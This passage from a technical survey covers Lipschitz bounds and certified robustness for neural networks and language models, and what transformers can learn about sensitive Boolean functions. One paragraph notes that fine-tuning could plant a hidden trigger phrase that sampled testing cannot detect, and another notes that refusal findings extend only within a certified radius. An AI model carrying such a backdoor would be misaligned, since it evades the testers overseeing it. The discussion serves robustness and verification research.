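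This argument does not show that a transformer of reasonable size could compute or learn such a function, and the way the bound is enforced is an obvious obstacle. With an attention scale of $1/d_Q$, queries and keys of RMS size 1 give scores between −1 and 1. One token can then receive at most $e^2\approx7.4$ times as much attention as another, and among 1000 tokens none can receive more than about 0.7%. Such a head cannot concentrate its attention on a single earlier word. The Shakespeare model's norm limit of about 2 allows queries and keys to reach a size of 2 for tokens of size 1. This raises the maximum ratio to $e^8\approx3000$, which may be part of why that model did well.

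Pethick found similar results in experiments with a single gated MLP. He generated the correct answers with a teacher network whose Lipschitz constant is roughly 1, so the task does not need a steep function. The bound is determined by a budget, the product of row length and spectral norm. Students trained with limits on the Frobenius norm or on single entries needed 64 to 4,096 times the teacher's budget to fit the task. At the same budget, limiting only the spectral norm gave an accuracy of at most 77.1%, while limiting row length and spectral norm separately gave 79.3%. At 70% accuracy, the certified radius was also 1.2 times as large with the separate limits. In a tall matrix the rows can be much shorter than the spectral norm, so limiting both allows larger singular values under the same proven bound. The advantage disappeared when only a few rows of the teacher's matrices were nonzero.

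These results suggest that accuracy is lost mainly because the bounds are loose, but they do not prove it. Nobody has yet trained a language model with both a small proven bound and competitive accuracy on web text. Measuring the local Lipschitz constants of the model with the $10^{264}$ bound on real text, and searching for inputs where they are largest, would help distinguish the two explanations. If even the largest constants found were modest, a tighter proof might certify similar models without loss of accuracy. If they were enormous, the training method would be relying on steepness that the task itself does not require.

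## What a bound guarantees about a model's answers

### The certified radius

A classifier or language model outputs a list of scores, called logits, one for each class or possible next token. Its top answer is the entry with the highest logit. Changing the input can change all the logits, but the top answer changes only if another logit overtakes the highest one. A Lipschitz bound on the logits therefore gives a distance the input can move without changing the top answer.

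Let $K$ be a Lipschitz bound from the input to the logits, with Euclidean lengths on both sides. Suppose answer $a$ leads answer $b$ by a gap $g$. If the input moves by $\delta$, the logits move by a vector $\Delta z$ of length at most $K\delta$, and the gap changes by $\Delta z_a-\Delta z_b$. This is the dot product of $\Delta z$ with a vector that has 1 in place $a$, −1 in place $b$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so the gap shrinks by at most $\sqrt2K\delta$. With $g$ as the gap between the top two logits, the answer stays the same for every change shorter than

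$$r=\frac{g}{\sqrt2\,K},$$

the certified radius. For a gap of 5 and a bound of 10, it is about 0.35. For a bound of $10^{100}$ it is $3.5\cdot10^{-100}$. Rounding alone changes an input by far more.

The factor $\sqrt2$ applies when we measure changes by Euclidean length. Brau and colleagues give a version for any $\ell_p$ norm, which replaces $\sqrt2$ with $2^{1/q}$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. If we measure changes by their largest entry ($p=\infty$), the factor is 2, because one logit can fall by $K\delta$ while another rises by the same amount.

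Root-mean-square (RMS) norms need more care, because a change of RMS size 1 in 50,000 logits has Euclidean length 224, and all of that change could be in the top two logits. If the bound of 10 is in RMS norms, as it is for the 145-million-parameter model of Newhouse and colleagues, a gap of 5 between them certifies an RMS radius of only 0.0016 by this argument.

Neither the gap nor the bound is very informative without the other. Brau and colleagues plot the gap around one image for a ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier. The gap is 10.2 at the image itself and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. At the same image, a network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 has a certified radius of 0.24. A smaller bound doesn't always mean different answers either, since dividing all the logits by 10 divides the bound by 10 and leaves every answer unchanged. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training Lipschitz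 classifiers, uses this scaling to treat the temperature in the training loss as part of the Lipschitz constant.

The theorem assumes exact real arithmetic, but the program that computes the radius can contain errors. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in the reference code of a well-known certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of test images of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that radius.

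### Attacking two image classifiers

Newhouse and colleagues tested whether networks with smaller Lipschitz bounds are more robust in practice. They trained two small MLPs to classify CIFAR-10 images into ten classes, and both reached about 45% accuracy on unmodified images. They trained one with Muon and a soft cap on the singular values, which gave it a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the other with AdamW and weight decay, which gave it a bound of 7,618.8. Then they attacked both on 2,000 test images, searching for the most damaging change of a given Euclidean length.

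The network with the low bound kept more of its accuracy as the permitted change grew. On clean images, it gave the correct class a lower average probability than the other network did, but that probability declined slowly, while the other network's dropped sharply.

Both bounds are in RMS norms. An image has 3,072 numbers and the output has 10, so we multiply the bounds by $\sqrt{10/3072}\approx0.057$ to get Euclidean bounds of about 0.87 and 435. If the top two logits differ by 1, the certified radius is 0.82 for the first network and 0.0016 for the second.

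The result fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the lower bound caused the robustness. The two networks also differ in optimizer, learning rate and weight decay, any of which could affect robustness, and the comparison includes only one network of each kind. The bound alone cannot be the cause, because dividing the second network's logits by 501 would lower its bound to 15.2 without changing its accuracy under attack. The relevant quantity is the bound relative to the typical gap, which the comparison leaves out. A better experiment would keep the optimizer and learning rate fixed, vary only the limit on the singular values, repeat each setting with several random seeds, and compare accuracy under attack with the certified radii.

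A successful attack gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, and the certified radius gives a lower limit. If an attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed.

### From pixels to words

To cover a change of wording, a certified radius has to reach from one token's embedding to another's. A user of a language model can only replace one token with another, whereas an attacker can change a pixel in an image by any small amount. The model looks up an embedding for each token, and the points between embeddings don't correspond to any text. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) examined GPT-2, Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B and concluded that most of the embedding space is not near any token. Meyer and colleagues point out that the size of the inputs is also automatically bounded, because there are finitely many of them.

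*LLaCO* (2026), a paper on generating text by diffusion, measured the angles between input embeddings in eight language models. For each of 4,096 tokens, it found the other token whose embedding was closest in direction, meaning the one with the highest cosine. If we scale all embeddings to length 1, a cosine of $c$ corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{2-2c}$. The table shows the results for three of the models, converted to distances.

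| Model | Nearest token, median | Nearest token, closest 1% | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.26 | below 0.99 | 1.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.17 | below 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Moonlight-16B | 1.02 | below 0.62 | 1.40 |

Half of the tokens in Qwen3-8B have no neighbour within 1.26, and a random token is only about 1.40 away. A ball just large enough to include a typical token's nearest neighbour therefore nearly reaches most of the vocabulary. Certifying a typical substitution by distance alone would come close to certifying that the model gives the same answer whatever word is in that position.

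Absolute distances between embeddings depend on how a model scales them. *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT* (2021) reports that Euclidean distances between a token and its near neighbours in BERT average less than 2. Multiplying all embeddings by 10 and dividing them by 10 inside the model would make these distances ten times larger and the Lipschitz bound ten times smaller, so a distance is informative only together with a bound for the same model.

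#### Can a bound of 10 certify one substitution?

The language model with a bound of 10 is the best candidate because its embeddings have RMS size 1. If the angles between them resemble those in the table, the table's distances are also the model's RMS distances. We can first improve the radius of 0.0016 by bounding the gap instead of the whole list of logits. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) does this with a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes.

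The model's logit for token $a$ is $8\,u_a\cdot h$, where $h$ is the final token vector and $u_a$ is a row of the last matrix, so the gap between the logits of $a$ and $b$ can change by at most $8\,\|u_a-u_b\|\,\|\Delta h\|$. If the last matrix has RMS norm 1, the layers before it contribute a factor of $10/8=1.25$ to the bound. The norm limit also keeps the root mean square length of the rows at or below 1. For two perpendicular rows of length 1, a gap of 5 guarantees that $a$ stays ahead of $b$ if every input token vector moves a Euclidean distance of up to 0.35, which at width 768 is an RMS distance of 0.013. The median distance from a token to its nearest neighbor is about a hundred times as large.

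Even the largest possible gap gives a radius too small to reach a typical token's nearest neighbor. No token vector in the model exceeds RMS size 1, so the gap is at most $8\,\|u_a-u_b\|\sqrt{768}$. Dividing this by the most that the gap can change per unit of movement gives a radius of at most 0.8 in RMS for any two tokens $a$ and $b$. In all eight models that *LLaCO* measured, the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbor is more than 1. The closest pairs in Moonlight-16B are within 0.8 of each other, but certifying a pair 0.62 apart would require a gap of about 240, which no realistic prediction has. For the model with a bound of $10^{264}$, the radius is far too small to reach any other token.

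This bound is still too loose for a single substitution, because it allows every token to change at once. We can get a tighter one by following one changed token through the network. Suppose each attention layer has one head, every matrix has RMS norm 1, and at least 1,000 tokens come before the one we replace. As the previous section showed, no later position can give the replaced token an attention weight above $\pi=e^2/1000\approx0.0074$. Let $b$ be the largest change so far at any later position. The values at those positions contribute at most $b$ to the change in the attention output, and the replaced value contributes at most $2\pi$. The change in the replaced token's score contributes at most another $2\pi$ by shifting attention weight, and the other score changes contribute at most $2b$. The sum is $3b+4\pi$, which the model multiplies by 1/3 and then by the residual weight 1/24.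 Each attention step therefore adds at most $\pi/18$ to $b$, and the MLP steps add nothing.

After twelve layers, $b$ is at most $2\pi/3\approx0.005$, and the gap at any later position has changed by at most about 1.5. A gap of 5 is then enough to certify any replacement of that one token, even one that reverses the meaning of the text. This works because each earlier token has so little weight in the model.

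#### Typos, synonyms and opposites

Other methods give tighter guarantees than a global Lipschitz bound, but many of them also don't cover a change of wording. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows whole sets of inputs through a transformer to prove which token an attention head attends to most. In BERT-tiny, it allows each entry of the embeddings to change by 0.001 to 0.002. Measured by the largest difference in any entry, the two closest tokens are 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbor is 0.106. For the deeper layers, the paper's working method relies partly on sampled error estimates with a safety factor, which is weaker than a proof.

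*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares its radius with the distances from words to their misspellings, synonyms and antonyms. For its toy classifier, the radius is $10^{-4}$, measured by the largest entry. This is well below the average distance between a word and the same word with one letter missing.

Words with nearby embeddings can also have different meanings. Models learn embeddings from the contexts words occur in, so opposites such as "increase" and "decrease", which occur in many of the same sentences, can end up close together. A certificate that covers both words guarantees that the model's answer stays the same when one replaces the other, even if the two questions need different answers.

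Certificates for text therefore work better with an explicit list of permitted changes. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) bound the effect of a word substitution by a linear term and a quadratic term, and they derive the quadratic term from limits on the model's second derivatives. They report up to 23.4% higher certified accuracy than earlier methods. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) measures distance by the number of edits to the text and derives Lipschitz bounds for that distance. These bounds also cover insertions and deletions, which can be large changes in embedding space because they shift all later tokens.

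*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certified BERT's robustness to synonym substitutions without bounding the network. The method randomly replaces words with permitted synonyms, runs the model on many such variants and takes the most common answer. Two texts that differ by a few synonyms produce overlapping sets of variants, which limits how much each answer's share of the runs can differ between them.

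Adding random Gaussian noise to a continuous input has a similar effect. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the share of noisy copies of $x$ that receive a given answer, and let $\Phi$ be the normal distribution function from the GELU formula. Brau and colleagues describe how $\Phi^{-1}(\hat f(x))$ then has Lipschitz constant at most $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This holds for any model, however steep. But the guarantee applies to the most common answer across noisy copies, not to the answer from a single run. Because one can only estimate the shares by sampling, it also holds only with high probability.

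### What happens to a generated text

A language model writes one token at a time and adds each token to its own input. With greedy decoding, it picks the token with the highest logit. If the top two logits are nearly tied, a tiny change in the prompt can swap their order, and every later step starts from a different text. The certified radius for a whole greedy output is therefore the radius at the step with the smallest gap. With $K=10$, if the gap is 5 at 99 steps and 0.01 at one step, the radius for all 100 tokens is 0.0007.

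The token probabilities change smoothly with the logits. Let $R$ be the most that the difference between any two logits can change, which is $\sqrt2K\delta$ for an input change of size $\delta$. Adding the same number to all logits doesn't change the probabilities, so we can shift the logit changes to lie between $-R/2$ and $R/2$. By Emadi's norm for the softmax, the absolute changes in the probabilities then add up to at most $R/2$. The total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens, is half this sum, so it is at most $R/4$.

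To extend this to a text of $T$ tokens, imagine writing two texts side by side, one from each prompt. Suppose the total variation distance between the next-token distributions is at most $\tau$ whenever the texts so far are the same. We can then draw the two next tokens together in such a way that they differ with probability at most $\tau$. The chance that the texts have separated anywhere in $T$ steps is at most

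$$1-(1-\tau)^T\le T\tau .$$

This chance is also an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two distributions over whole texts, so the changes at each step add up at most linearly. With $K=10$ and $\delta=0.001$, we get $R\approx0.014$ and $\tau\approx0.0035$. The probability that a 100-token text has a given property, such as containing a certain claim, then changes by at most 0.35 by the linear formula and 0.30 by the exact one. After about 280 tokens, the linear formula exceeds 1, so it gives no information.

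The total variation limit of 0.30 is useless for rare events, because it only guarantees that a harmful text with a probability of one in a million stays below about 30%. A limit on probability ratios is much stronger here. Because the logarithm of a token's probability changes by at most $R$, the probability of any set of texts of length $T$ changes by a factor of at most $e^{TR}$. In the example this factor is about 4.1, so one in a million becomes at most about four in a million.

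The decoding method can remove this smoothness. In Nair's softmax bound, halving the temperature doubles the constant. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy choice and the bound grows without limit. Methods that drop all but the most likely tokens also make the probabilities jump, because a tiny change can move a token into or out of the permitted set.

We can also estimate the change between two specific prompts without a Lipschitz bound. We generate texts from one prompt, compute the next-token probabilities under both prompts at each step, and add up the total variation distances between them over each text. The average of these sums is an upper limit on the distance between the two distributions over texts, up to sampling error. It applies only to the prompts we tried, whereas a Lipschitz bound covers all prompts within the given distance.

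### Small changes to the weights

Rounding and fine-tuning change the weights instead of the prompt, but the argument from the logits onward is the same. A weight bound gives a value of $R$, and a greedy answer cannot change if its gap is above $R$. The next-token distribution moves by at most $R/4$ in total variation, and the limits for a text of $T$ tokens follow as before.

The guarantee can be useful if only the last matrix changes. Suppose the final token vector has length 27.7, each row of the matrix has length 1, and every entry is rounded to bfloat16, with a relative error of at most 1/256. The change to each row then has length at most 1/256, so each logit moves by at most 0.11 and the difference between two logits by at most 0.22. The top answer stays the same if its logit exceeds every other logit by more than 0.22. For a change in the first layer, $R$ is usually far too large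 to guarantee anything, as shown in the section on weight bounds.

A small $R$ would be valuable for fine-tuned models because it would hold for every prompt. Suppose $R=0.01$ and the original model gives a certain 100-token response a probability of $10^{-30}$ on every prompt. Fine-tuning could then raise this probability to at most about $2.7\cdot10^{-30}$, even on a prompt with a trigger phrase that no tester knows. Comparing the two models on sampled prompts cannot rule out such a trigger. No weight bound derived so far for a full-size language model gives an $R$ close to 0.01, and fine-tuning that noticeably improves a model has to change some of its probabilities by more than this $R$ allows.

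### What the size of a bound does not show

A model with a large bound may still be stable, since the bound may be far above the true Lipschitz constant, and even the true constant describes only the steepest point. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) examined text classifiers such as BERT and found that, for 90.66% of the texts, more than nine in ten random combinations of permitted word substitutions left the answer unchanged. Yet almost every text also had some combination that changed it. Random errors would rarely produce such a combination, but an attacker can find one by searching.

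A small bound does not show that a model's answers are right. A model that returns the same logits for every input has Lipschitz constant 0 and is wrong most of the time. Brau and colleagues note that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate guarantees that it stays wrong on nearby inputs. Research on image classifiers therefore reports certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen size. This measure needs a correct label for each input, which open-ended text usually lacks.

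A small edit sometimes should change a model's answer. "Take the tablets with food" and "Do not take the tablets with food" differ by two words, and a model that treats them alike is dangerous. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) found words in film reviews whose safe radius was larger than the whole embedding space of a small convolutional network, so replacing such a word could never change the classification. This is reassuring for a word like "the", but it is a fault when the word expresses the reviewer's opinion.

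Likewise, a model that reliably helps with a dangerous request can have as small a bound as one that reliably refuses. If testers find that a model refuses a request, a certificate extends that finding only to inputs within the certified radius. A paraphrase or translation can share hardly any tokens with the original, so it lies far outside any radius computed so far. Testers have to try it separately.

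## Sensitivity to single tokens and what transformers can learn

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a model's output can change when one token changes, so it can also limit what the model can compute. The simplest test cases are functions of bit strings, where each bit is a token and the output is yes or no.

The Boolean sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of bits whose flip changes the answer. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes it as a discrete counterpart of smoothness. Its average over all strings of length $n$ is the average sensitivity. Research on transformers often uses three functions: PARITY asks whether the number of 1s is even, MAJORITY whether more than half of the bits are 1, and FIRST whether the first bit is 1. For strings of 100 bits, they compare as follows:

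| Function | Average sensitivity | Strings with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 100 | none |
| MAJORITY | 8.0 | 84% |
| FIRST | 1 | none |

MAJORITY is insensitive at most strings. But if a string has exactly 50 ones, changing any of its 50 zeros reverses the answer.

### Why one token among many has little influence

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, showed that when the weights and token vectors are bounded, changing one token moves the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by $n$. We can derive this from the Jacobian of attention. For one head without a mask, with scores bounded by $\alpha=\|A\|B^2$, no softmax weight exceeds $e^{2\alpha}/n$, as in the length-free bounds.

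Suppose token $q$ changes by a vector $\Delta x_q$ of length $\delta$ and all other tokens stay fixed. At another position $i$, only the score between $i$ and $q$ changes, and to first order the output moves by

$$\Delta o_i=p_{iq}\,W_V\big(\Delta x_q+(x_q-\bar x_i)\,\Delta s_{iq}\big).$$

The value path and the score path both contain the factor $p_{iq}$. The score changes by at most $\|A\|B\delta$, and $x_q-\bar x_i$ has length at most $2B$. Adding up these small steps along the line from the old token to the new one gives

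$$\|\Delta o_i\|\le\frac{e^{2\alpha}}{n}\,L\,\delta,\qquad L=(1+2\alpha)\,\|W_V\| .$$

With $\alpha=1$, $\|W_V\|=1$ and 1,000 tokens, the output moves by at most $0.022\,\delta$. Hahn's printed proof leaves out the score path. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) includes it and gets the same dependence on $n$.

In a deeper network, the other positions pass on their own small changes. Let $a$ be the change at the flipped position and $b$ the largest change anywhere else. An attention step with its residual addition turns these into at most

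$$(1+L)\,a\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1+L)\,b+\frac{e^{2\alpha}L}{n}\,a .$$

Suppose the MLP step and the normalization together multiply both by at most $M$. Starting from $a=\delta$ and $b=0$, after $N$ layers with the same limits we have

$$b\le\frac{N\,M^N(1+L)^{N-1}\,e^{2\alpha}L}{n}\,\delta .$$

The constant grows exponentially with depth but does not depend on $n$. With a causal mask, position $i$ averages over only $i$ tokens, so flipping the first token affects early positions more, and they pass the effect on to later ones. The same calculation then bounds the effect at the last position by a quantity proportional to $(\ln n)^{N-1}/n$, which still tends to zero as $n$ grows.

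This limit constrains a model of PARITY at every string, because flipping any bit changes the correct answer. Suppose the model answers yes with an output of at least $\xi$ and no with an output of at most $-\xi$. Each flip must then move the output by at least $2\xi$, but can move it by at most $C/n$ for some constant $C$, so the margin $\xi$ cannot exceed $C/(2n)$. The model can still be right about every string, but its confidence must fall towards 50% as strings get longer. Hahn points out that large enough weights avoid the problem for any fixed maximum length.

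### When the limit matters

The factor $e^{2\alpha}$ makes the limit useless for many trained models. At $\alpha=5$, $e^{2\alpha}$ is about 22,000, so the limit on a softmax weight is above 1, and therefore uninformative, for sequences shorter than about 22,000 tokens. Castin and colleagues found a related exponent between 100 and 1,000 in pretrained BERT and GPT-2. With an exponent of 100, the limit would be uninformative below about $10^{43}$ tokens.

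So a single "not" in a real prompt can have a large effect. If a head gives "not" a score 6.9 higher than each of 999 other tokens, the word receives about half of the attention. Scores between −3.5 and 3.5 allow a gap this large. By contrast, under the assumptions of the previous section, one distant word could hardly reverse a confident answer from the language model with a Lipschitz bound of 10.

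A single negation resembles FIRST, since the answer depends on one token that the model has to find. Nested negations are harder. Hahn notes that evaluating a chain of them amounts to computing PARITY, because two negations cancel. Ordinary sentences rarely contain more than a few negations, so the answer depends on only a few tokens.

FIRST shows how the $1/n$ limit can cause failures in practice. If the first token's score exceeds every other score by $c$, its attention weight is $e^c/(e^c+n-1)$, which shrinks as the string gets longer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, trained small transformers on FIRST with strings of 10 bits. These transformers did hardly better than chance on strings of 1,000 bits.

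Multiplying all scores by $\ln n$ fixed this. With $c=1$, the weight on the first token becomes $n/(2n-1)$, which is about one half at any length. The limit $e^{2\alpha}$ now grows with $n$ and cancels the $1/n$. Chiang and Cholak also tested the change on a translation model trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 11.4 to 12.4. The change made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had the same range of lengths.

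Larger scores do not solve PARITY in the same way, because every token matters and a head cannot give a large weight to all of them. Hahn studied the extreme case, hard attention, where each head attends only to its highest-scoring token. He proved that fixing a small fraction of the bits can draw the attention of every head to them. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits, however long the string is, so the model cannot compute PARITY.

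### How LayerNorm makes PARITY possible

Chiang and Cholak nevertheless constructed a two-layer transformer that gets PARITY right at every length. It works in three steps:

1. The first attention layer weights all positions equally, which gives $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of 1s.
2. The MLP compares $k/n$ with the position $i/n$ stored in each token vector. It writes $1/n$ at position $k$ and zero everywhere else.
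3. Two heads in the second layer average these entries. One favours odd positions and the other even positions, so the sign of their difference shows whether $k$ is odd.

For even $n$, the result is $\pm2\tanh(c)/n^2$, where $c$ sets how strongly the heads' attention is weighted toward their positions. At $c=1$ and $n=100$, this is $\pm0.00015$. The sign is correct, but the probability of the right answer is only 50.004%.

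LayerNorm can enlarge this tiny signal. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that places the signal $s$ and its negative $-s$ in a vector whose other entries are all zero. With $\varepsilon=0$, LayerNorm turns them into $\pm\sqrt{d/2}$, however small $s$ was, and the output layer can make the answer as confident as desired. This works because LayerNorm without $\varepsilon$ has no Lipschitz constant. With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the steepest slope is 316, so this last normalization raises a signal of 0.00015 only to about 0.05, and the confidence still approaches zero as $n$ grows.

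Chiang and Cholak could not train a transformer to solve PARITY, either with the same number of layers and heads as their construction or with many other settings. The construction depends on one weight that computes $k/n$. If $k=50$ and this weight is 2% too large, the MLP marks position 51 instead of 50 and the answer flips. When they varied this weight, the loss rose and fell so rapidly around the correct value that gradient descent would have great difficulty finding it.

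### Steep and isolated solutions

Hahn and Rofin prove that every transformer that computes a highly sensitive function on long strings has this fragility. They define the blowup of a string as the product, over all layers, of the largest value of $1+1/\sigma$ at any position, where $\sigma$ is the number LayerNorm divides by. With $H$ heads and an average sensitivity of $\mathrm{as}_n(f)$, they show that

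$$C\cdot\mathbb E\big[\text{Blowup}^2\big]\ge\frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n\ln n}}-\frac Hn ,$$

where the average is over random strings and $C$ depends on the sizes of the weights. For PARITY the right side grows roughly like $\sqrt n$, so either the weights or the blowup must grow with length. For FIRST and MAJORITY it stays bounded.

A new step in the proof removes the exponential dependence on the scores from the first layer. For all but a small fraction of strings, the total effect of all single flips on a first-layer head's attention grows only like $\ln n$, whatever its query and key matrices are. For example, if a head attends to any 1 it finds, flipping any bit in a string of all zeros moves its attention to that bit. But most strings already contain many 1s, so another one changes little. The exponential dependence remains in later layers. For the two-layer models of width 128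 in Hahn and Rofin's experiments, $C$ contains a factor of $e^{512}\approx10^{222}$ if the product of the query and key matrices in the second layer has norm 1. The inequality would then require no extra blowup at any practical length.

The second theorem assumes that the average sensitivity grows like $\mu n$ and that the width is more than 12 times the number of layers. On sufficiently long strings, even an arbitrarily small random change to the weights then changes the output by a mean square of at least $\mu/2$, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with width. If the outputs are exactly 1 or −1, $\mu$ replaces $\mu/2$ in this bound. PARITY has $\mu=1$, so the error approaches 1, the same as for a model that always outputs 0.

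In the proof, a large blowup requires a tiny $\sigma$, which means that a token vector's entries are almost equal just before normalization. A random change to the preceding bias almost always makes them less equal, which removes the blowup and most of the sensitivity. Solutions for PARITY are therefore isolated in weight space.

Hahn and Rofin tested the prediction with small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each length and function. They added random noise with standard deviation 0.02 to each weight and measured the mean squared change in the output, which they call sharpness. Sharpness rose by 0.05 per additional bit for PARITY, 0.0018 for MAJORITY and 0.00006 for FIRST. For PARITY, it was close to 1 at about 30 bits. In 39 successful runs on PARITY with 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the training loss fell to zero.

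The pattern thus appears at much shorter lengths than those at which the theorems take effect. The theorems also describe the loss around a solution, not the path training takes to it. They cover transformers without a causal mask, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether masked models have the same limits.

### How much of weight space can compute a function

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, by Blanka Kövér and colleagues, examines the volume of the region of weight space that computes a given function. It requires a fixed margin $\xi$ on every string. The weights come from a bounded set and do not change with string length.

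#### With a positive ε

If $\varepsilon>0$, normalization has a limited slope and two bounds follow. Moving the weights by a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $Kr$, where $K$ is the same for every string of every length. The layer-swapping sum gives the same kind of bound. The paper's proof bounds the softmax step in the Euclidean norm, which would introduce a factor of $\sqrt n$. Measuring the largest change in the scores and the total change in the attention weights, as in Emadi's bound, avoids this factor, so the result holds.

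The second bound is Hahn's, which limits the effect of one flip to $C/n$ at length $n$. If a function is not constant at that length, at least one flip changes the answer. To recognize the function with margin $\xi$, the transformer must move its output by at least $2\xi$ on that flip. A transformer with fixed weights and a fixed margin therefore fails at every length above $C/(2\xi)$ where the function is not constant.

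Kövér and colleagues conclude that a transformer with $\varepsilon>0$ becomes a constant function on long strings. This is too strong, because the margin requirement covers every string. A head that averages the bits can separate strings with 60% ones from strings with 40% ones by the same margin at any length, and it fails only on more balanced strings. But most random strings are nearly balanced, and the $C/n$ limit implies that the output's variance over random strings is at most $C^2/(4n)$.

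The weight bound also limits how many functions a transformer with $P$ weights can recognize at any one length. Two different functions disagree on some string, where their outputs are at least $2\xi$ apart, so their weights must be at least $2\xi/K$ apart. Balls of radius $\xi/K$ around the weights therefore do not overlap, and comparing volumes gives at most

$$\Big(1+\frac{K\,D}{\xi}\Big)^P$$

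functions, where $D$ is the largest distance between two allowed weight settings. For a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights and $KD/\xi=10^{40}$, this is about $10^{5\cdot10^9}$. Storing each weight in 16 bits gives a smaller limit without any Lipschitz bound, about $10^{6\cdot10^8}$.

#### With ε equal to zero

Without $\varepsilon$, some weights can amplify a tiny signal by any factor, as in the PARITY construction. Kövér and colleagues show that such weights are extremely rare. For a fixed string and random weights, large amplification requires a token vector within a small distance $r$ of having equal entries. A random bias achieves this with probability of order $r^{d-1}$, because the vector's deviation from equal entries must be small in $d-1$ independent directions at once. With high probability, the amplification therefore grows too slowly with $n$ to offset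 the factor $1/n$ in the effect of a flip.

The main theorem extends this to the whole sensitivity profile, the number of strings with each value of sensitivity. With probability 1 over the choice of weights, a transformer with $N$ layers has at least

$$n^{\frac{d-1}{2N}-5}$$

strings with sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length $n$. PARITY and FIRST have no such strings, so almost every choice of weights fails to recognize them with a fixed margin on long inputs. FIRST fails although its average sensitivity is only 1, so an argument based on the average would have missed it.

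For width 768 and 12 layers, the formula gives about $n^{27}$ strings. This exceeds $2^n$, the total number of strings of length $n$, for lengths between 2 and about 200, so "sufficiently large" must mean longer than about 200. For long strings, the formula understates the count. For each string, almost all weight settings give sensitivity 0. Averaging over strings shows that almost all weight settings give sensitivity 0 at almost all strings, if the width is more than about six times the number of layers. The number of such strings therefore grows exponentially with length. The paper reports this growth in its experiments but leaves it as an open question.

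The paper conjectures that MAJORITY is different, and that the weights recognizing it with a fixed margin fill a region of positive volume. Its own result for a single string rules this out when the width is more than about four times the number of layers. If the weights recognize MAJORITY, then in a string of even length with equally many zeros and ones, changing a zero to a 1 must move the output by at least $2\xi$. The share of weight space where at least one flip in such a string has so large an effect shrinks to zero as the strings get longer. Weights that work at every length would have to lie in all of these regions, so their total volume is zero.

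MAJORITY needs a threshold of exactly one half, and a tiny change in a bias shifts it. If the threshold moves to 50.1%, the model wrongly rejects 10,000-bit strings with 5,001 to 5,010 ones. At a million bits, it misclassifies almost half of all strings. At unlimited length, PARITY, FIRST and MAJORITY therefore all have zero volume, so volume alone cannot explain why transformers learn two of them easily.

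### From random weights to trained models

The set of weights that recognize FIRST at every length can have zero volume even if the set that works at any given length has positive volume. If a transformer recognizes FIRST on 100-bit strings with some margin, so do all transformers with nearly the same weights, and training may well find one of them. The paper's description of FIRST as "provably unlearnable" therefore applies only to recognizing it on inputs of every length.

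Kövér and colleagues measured sensitivity in random and trained models with 2 to 6 layers. For each of four ways of choosing random weights, they tested 500 transformers on strings of 100 bits, using ten samples of 10,000 strings. The great majority of strings had sensitivity at or near 0. All these models used a small positive $\varepsilon$, so the experiment does not directly test the theorem for $\varepsilon=0$.

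They then trained transformers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits and tested them on 1,000 others. Every model trained on FIRST or MAJORITY learned it perfectly, and the measured sensitivities matched the correct values, which are 1 for FIRST and either 0 or about 50 for MAJORITY. The test included many difficult cases for MAJORITY, because flipping one bit can change the answer for about 16% of random 100-bit strings. Models trained on PARITY had higher sensitivity on some strings, but none had the correct value of 100 on every string. When the models learned versions of PARITY and MAJORITY that depend on only 5 to 50 of the bits, the patterns resembled those for the full functions.

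These results show that training can move a model far from the low sensitivity of its random starting weights. The paper argues that the starting distribution still matters, because under Bayesian updating a region that starts with zero probability stays at zero after any amount of data. But gradient descent is not Bayesian updating, and at a fixed length the relevant regions have nonzero probability.

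Hahn and Rofin tested more directly which functions training favors. They trained transformers on random functions of 10 bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Because the functions were random, the training data did not determine the labels of the remaining strings. With the models' predictions as the missing labels, the completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals, and the difference was larger with fewer training strings. New transformers trained on the completed functions also had lower sharpness than ones trained on the originals. This is evidence that trained transformers are biased toward low sensitivity, at least when they are small.

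Such a preference can lead a model to the wrong function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trains models on strings with some bits flipped by noise and labels computed from the original strings. Suppose the true function is 1 only when five given bits are all 1, and each bit flips with probability 20%. If all five bits are 1 in the noisy string, the chance that they were all originally 1 is $0.8^5\approx33\%$. The best guess is therefore always 0, which is a constant function with zero sensitivity.

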